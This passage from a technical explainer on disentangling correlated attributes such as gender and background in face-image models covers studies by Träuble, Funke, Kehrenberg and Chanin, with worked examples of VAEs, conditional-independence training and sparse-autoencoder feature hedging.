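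Similar pairs are harder to find for faces. Video can show one person in front of several backgrounds, though the lighting on the face often changes too. But it can't show the same person with a different gender and everything else unchanged. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that in applications where fairness matters, it may be impossible to intervene on attributes such as sex or race.

Training on pairs that vary only the background doesn't guarantee that a model will separate background from gendered appearance. In the linear example, gendered appearance predicts part of the background, 0.6*g*. A model could use one unit for *g* and another for *b* − 0.6*g*, the part that gendered appearance doesn't predict. When only the background changes, only the second unit changes, so this code passes every same-person test. Its units are also statistically independent, as a VAE's reference distribution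 requires. But raising the first unit by one standard deviation still lightens the background by 0.3 standard deviations.

Closing the loophole requires pairs that share a background but show different people. Red-carpet photographs could supply these, since many guests pose in front of the same sponsor board. If a woman and a man pose in front of the same board, the unit for *b* − 0.6*g* has different values for the two pictures, so averaging those values would cause an error. Together, the two kinds of pair could separate the background from the person, but not gender from age, hair or anything else that differs between two guests.

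The CelebA experiment in *Disentanglement of Latent Representations via Causal Interventions* shows that matching photographs by their labels is a poor substitute. The paper's model compresses each image into a grid of codes from a fixed vocabulary. A second network then learns which codes to change for an action such as "add blond hair". The two photographs in each of its training pairs have the same labels except for the one that the action changes.

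The researchers used only six CelebA labels: arched eyebrows, bags under the eyes, baldness, bangs, black hair and blond hair. Gender wasn't among them, so two matched pictures could show a man and a woman. CelebA has few blond men, so if we ignore the other five labels, about 46% of the pairs that add blond hair go from a man to a woman, and only 3% go from a woman to a man. A model that learns the typical difference between the two pictures will also learn to make the face more feminine.

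That matches the earlier result, in which making the hair blond often changed the face to a woman's. The model also associated baldness with men, and its images of women got noticeably worse when it changed their baldness. According to the paper's main text, the learned causal graph should remove spurious correlations caused by unbalanced data, but according to the appendix, such correlations caused these CelebA failures.

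In the paper, the model also had to identify which label had changed between two pictures. For blond hair, it was correct on all 64 pairs in a batch. This is weak evidence that the model separated hair color from gender, because a change from a man to a woman is a good clue that the "blond" label has changed.

### Labels for every training image

Labels don't guarantee separation, even when every training image has them. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of training an encoder with full labels. In each, the code has one part per attribute, and a linear classifier or regression predicts each attribute from its own part. The first method uses only the prediction error. The second also makes the parts statistically independent. The third instead makes them independent only among images with the same value of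 an attribute.

Requiring the parts of a representation to be independent is too strict when the attributes are correlated. If one part recorded gender perfectly and the other recorded the background perfectly, the parts would be as strongly correlated as gender and background are. Funke and colleagues prove that if two attributes share any information and the parts share none, at least one part must lose information about its attribute. In a linear model with a correlation of 0.8, if the first part records gender exactly, the second can contain only the 36% of the background's variance that gender doesn't predict.

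The third method requires

$$I(z_1;z_2\mid s_1)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(z_1;z_2\mid s_2)=0$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the attributes, z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding parts of the code, and I is the information that the parts share once we know the attribute after the bar. If s₁ is gender, the two parts must tell us nothing about each other among women alone or among men alone. A code that records both attributes perfectly meets this requirement. Among women, the gender part is constant, so it can't vary with the background part. If some background leaked into the gender part, the two would vary together among women and break the rule.

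Funke and colleagues first solved a linear example exactly. Two attributes have a correlation of 0.8, and the encoder receives a slightly noisy measurement of each, x₁ and x₂:

| Training method | Estimate of the first attribute | Variance explained, correlated data | Variance explained, uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels and independence | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
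| Labels and conditional independence | x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

If the first attribute is feminine appearance and the second is background lightness, the labels-only method rates a face as slightly more feminine when the wall behind it is lighter. This helps on correlated data because the wall's lightness compensates for noise in the measurement of the face. Requiring independence overcorrects, and the same face is rated much less feminine against a lighter wall. Requiring conditional independence instead removes the wall's effect.

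The top row also shows a risk in Träuble and colleagues' regression-based repair. If the units are noisy and the labelled images have the same correlation as the training set, the regression will keep some of the mixing. Labelling some images that break the correlation would reduce this problem.

For a test on real photographs, Funke and colleagues used the CelebA labels "Male" and "Smiling". They selected 10,260 training images in which the two had a correlation of 0.8, so that most men smiled and most women didn't. In CelebA as a whole, the correlation is weak and negative. To enforce conditional independence, they took images with the same label, such as all the women in a batch, and shuffled one part of the code among them. They trained a second network to distinguish shuffled codes from real ones, and trained the encoder to make the two indistinguishable.

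The errors on validation images were:

| Training method | Unsmiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Unsmiling men (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Labels and independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| Labels and conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

Conditional independence halved the errors on unsmiling men but roughly doubled those on the common combinations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common each group is among the faces the model is used on. The average error falls from 23% to 16% if all four groups are equally common, but rises from about 8% to 10% if 90% of the faces have the common combinations, as happens when two evenly split labels have a correlation of 0.8. Unsmiling men still had nearly three times the error rate of smiling men, so the correlation continued to have some influence.

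The researchers also trained models with only one unit per attribute and scored them on images without the correlation. The average DCI disentanglement score was 0.46 with labels only, 0.60 with independence and 0.81 with conditional independence. The mutual information gap was 0.51, 0.46 and 0.67, in the same order. The interventional robustness score of Suter and colleagues was nearly the same for all three methods (0.52, 0.55 and 0.53), and the differences were smaller than the uncertainty from training only five models per method.

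Conditional independence gave better results than the other two methods even when the researchers kept labels for only some of the images, down to 513 per attribute. However, someone must still choose the attributes and label them.

The shuffling also works only with categories, so a researcher would have to sort a continuous measure such as background lightness into groups. As with the robustness score, differences between women's and men's backgrounds could remain within each group. The training would penalize the resulting correlation between the parts and discard some real information, as requiring full independence does on a larger scale. Finer groups would preserve more of this information but contain fewer images each.

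Funke and colleagues avoided VAEs because a VAE's compression penalty encourages full independence between all units, which conflicts with their conditional independence rule. They trained their CelebA encoder without a decoder, so they could not test how its units would affect a generated face. Applying that rule to a VAE would probably require changing its reference distribution.

### Removing gender from a picture

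Some methods try to remove an attribute instead of giving it a separate unit. In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) used an invertible network, which turns an image into a code without losing information, so it can run backwards to recover the image. They divided the code into two parts. They trained a classifier to predict CelebA's gender label from the first part and trained the network to make that prediction fail, which pushed gender information into the second part. Setting the second part to zero and running the network backwards then gives an image that should contain no information about gender.

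In some of the resulting pictures, skin tone changed along with gender, which Kehrenberg and colleagues attribute to the correlation between the two. They see it as an advantage that people can notice this by looking at the pictures, since it would be much harder to discover from the code alone.

A method can make such changes even when it fully meets its objective. The retained part must not predict gender, so it can't keep any attribute that does. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that removing gender may also remove makeup such as lipstick, which they consider arguably desirable. In the linear example, the method would have to replace the background *b* with *b* − 0.6*g*. It would darken the wall behind a woman whose face is one standard deviation more feminine than average by 0.3 standard deviations, and lighten the wall behind an equally masculine man by the same amount. A change in the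 wall would therefore not prove that the network had confused background with gender.

Kehrenberg and colleagues also built a VAE whose decoder receives the gender label directly, so that the code doesn't need to contain it. They argue that this works for simple attributes but not for gender. One yes-or-no value can't describe every visible feature that varies with gender, so the code must contain some of that information for the decoder to rebuild the face accurately.

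The invertible network was still useful for a practical task. The researchers trained smile classifiers on an extreme subset of CelebA images in which the smile label always matched the gender label, or was always its opposite. Classifiers that used images altered by the network were more accurate and treated women and men more equally than the alternatives the researchers tested. But the network had first learned from a more representative set of CelebA images with gender labels. If the network had learned only from the extreme subset, removing gender would also have removed smiling. The researchers also avoided lipstick as a target because it was too closely correlated with gender.

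### Assuming that every combination can occur

The method in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* needs no labels. To make the units cover every combination of values, it adds this penalty to the training objective for each batch of images:

$$\sum_{i<j}\;\max_{z\in Z_i\times Z_j}\;\min_{z'\in Z_{ij}}\lVert z-z'\rVert$$

Z_i and Z_j are the sets of values that units i and j take in the batch, and Z_ij is the set of pairs of values that occur in the same image. For each pair of units, the method combines every value in Z_i with every value in Z_j and measures the distance from each combination to the nearest one in Z_ij. It keeps the largest distance for each pair of units and adds these distances up over all pairs.

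Suppose that background and gender each have the values 0 and 1, and a batch contains all four combinations. If each unit records one attribute, every combination of unit values occurs and the penalty is 0. If the code is rotated by 45°, the codes lie at the corners of a diamond. Some combinations of unit values are 0.71 away from the nearest actual code, so the penalty is 0.71. The penalty is the same whether men on light backgrounds make up half of the batch or appear only once.

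If the batch contains no men on light backgrounds, the disentangled code lacks one combination and its penalty is 1. The rotated code still has a penalty of 0.71, so the method now favours the wrong code. This is a practical concern for CelebA, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. A random batch of 64 images has only a 42% chance of including a blond man.

The researchers trained more than 20,000 models on Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D. The table below lists some of the median DCI disentanglement scores, out of 100, measured on uncorrelated images. In the last column, one attribute was correlated with all the others, much as "Male" is correlated with many labels in CelebA.

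| Images and method | No correlation | One correlated pair | One attribute correlated with all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 38.0 |
| Shapes3D, with the penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 63.5 |
| dSprites, β-VAE | 32.2 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| dSprites, with the penalty | 49.9 | 19.7 | 15.8 |
| MPI3D, β-VAE | 25.6 | 20.5 | 11.8 |
| MPI3D, with the penalty | 32.8 | 28.4 | 16.1 |

The new penalty improved every score, but correlations still lowered them substantially. When one attribute was correlated with all the others, models trained with the new penalty scored lower than an ordinary β-VAE trained on uncorrelated images. On MPI3D, the best results came from removing the β-VAE's usual compression penalty, which suggests that pushing units to be independent did more harm than good there.

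In practice, the training images didn't contain every combination. For the correlated pairs, the researchers set σ to 0.1 in Träuble and colleagues' formula, which makes the most extreme mismatch, such as the largest object at the smallest viewing angle, about e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as a perfect match. The penalty therefore helped even though it assumes that every combination appears. This is encouraging for faces, but the experiments don't explain why the penalty still helped, and none of them used photographs of people.

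### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods produce codes for images. Sparse autoencoders, which came up earlier, instead re-express the activity of an already trained model in many, mostly inactive units. A sparse autoencoder encodes the activity a, rebuilds it as â, and minimizes

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda S$$

where S is a penalty on active units and λ is its weight. Some versions instead simply limit the number of active units. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because single units in ordinary networks often respond to several unrelated concepts, and they hope that each sparse unit will respond to only one.

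*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that correlated features can still merge when a sparse autoencoder has fewer units than there are features in the activity. One of the paper's simplest cases can be adapted to faces. Suppose 100 photographs include 25 women, five of whom stand in front of a white sponsor board, and no man stands in front of one. The face model represents "woman" and "white board" as perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1 when present. The sparse autoencoder has only one unit, which reads and writes along the same direction.

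If the unit encodes only "woman", it reconstructs the 20 women without the board perfectly but misses the board in five photographs. Tilting the unit slightly towards "white board" reduces those five errors and introduces a small error for the other women. The total squared error is lowest when the tilt is about 13°:

| Photographs | Number | Error per photograph, "woman" only | Error per photograph, tilted unit |
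|---|---|---|---|
| Women without the board | 20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Women in front of the board | 5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Men | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Total error | | 5.0 | 3.8 |

The calculation is almost the same as for the linear VAE, with averages of squares and products in place of variances and a covariance:

$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\times0.05}{0.25-0.05}=0.5$$

Here 0.25 is the share of photographs with a woman, and 0.05 is the share with a board, all of which also have a woman. The tilted unit contains about a quarter as much "white board" as "woman", which matches the result from the sparse autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues trained on features with these frequencies.

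The unit is entangled in both its input and its output. A man in front of a white board would activate it at 0.23, whereas a pure "woman" unit would stay at 0. Turning the unit on would also add some of the board to the face model's activity.

This kind of mixing is harder to notice than a unit that responds to unrelated attributes, such as hats and open mouths. The strongest examples for that unit may fall into visibly different groups, some with hats and some with open mouths. In the invented case, women in front of the board activate the unit at 1.20 and other women at 0.97, so the top examples all show a woman and a white board. These examples look consistent, and a researcher could name the unit after either attribute. Photographs that activate the unit more weakly, and those that show only one of the two attributes, would be more informative.

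Chanin and colleagues found that a stronger sparsity penalty only sometimes helps. It can't remove the mixing in the example, because the board never appears without a woman, so the mixing doesn't activate the unit on any extra photographs. If the board sometimes appears without a woman, the mixing makes the unit active more often, and a strong enough penalty can prevent it. If the board appears less often with women than without them, the unit acquires a negative amount of "white board", which a stronger penalty doesn't remove.

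Adding units is more effective. When Chanin and colleagues gave the sparse autoencoder two units, it separated the two features whether they were positively or negatively correlated, as long as neither feature depended entirely on the other. But real models have many more than two features, and nobody knows how many units would be enough.

To measure the problem in real models, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two small language models, then added 64 units and continued training. If an old unit had absorbed part of a feature that now had its own unit, the old unit's direction should move away from the new unit's. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. The mixing was much worse in narrow sparse autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 units or fewer. Some mixing remained at 65,536 units, the largest size they tried.

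In one case, the researchers added a single unit to a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units. The new unit seemed to respond to style sheet links in web page code. The old unit that changed most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. The researchers named both units by reading the passages that activated them most strongly, so the names have the weakness described above. The movement between the units is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets those passages.

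The same procedure could test a supposed gender unit in a sparse autoencoder trained on a face model. If the unit also partly represents the background, adding units should eventually give the background its own unit and reduce its share in the old one. How strong the effect would be for faces, where a few large bundles of attributes are correlated with gender, is unclear from the language-model results.

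More units can cause a different error, called absorption, when one feature occurs only together with another. With two units in the invented example, the "woman" unit may switch off for women in front of the board, while the "white board" unit adds both the board and the woman to the reconstruction. Training favors this because using one active unit instead of two reduces the sparsity penalty. A researcher who tested the "woman" unit only by turning it on would find a pure effect on the output and miss the five women it fails to detect.

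The matryoshka sparse autoencoder, an existing design, reduces absorption by making small groups of units reconstruct the activity on their own. But each small group is a narrow sparse autoencoder, so correlated features merge more. Chanin and colleagues tried giving these groups less weight, so that absorption and merging partly cancel. In an artificial example with one general feature and three that depended on it, this recovered the features almost perfectly. On a language model it improved most of their measures, but they showed that one weight per group can't always balance every feature.
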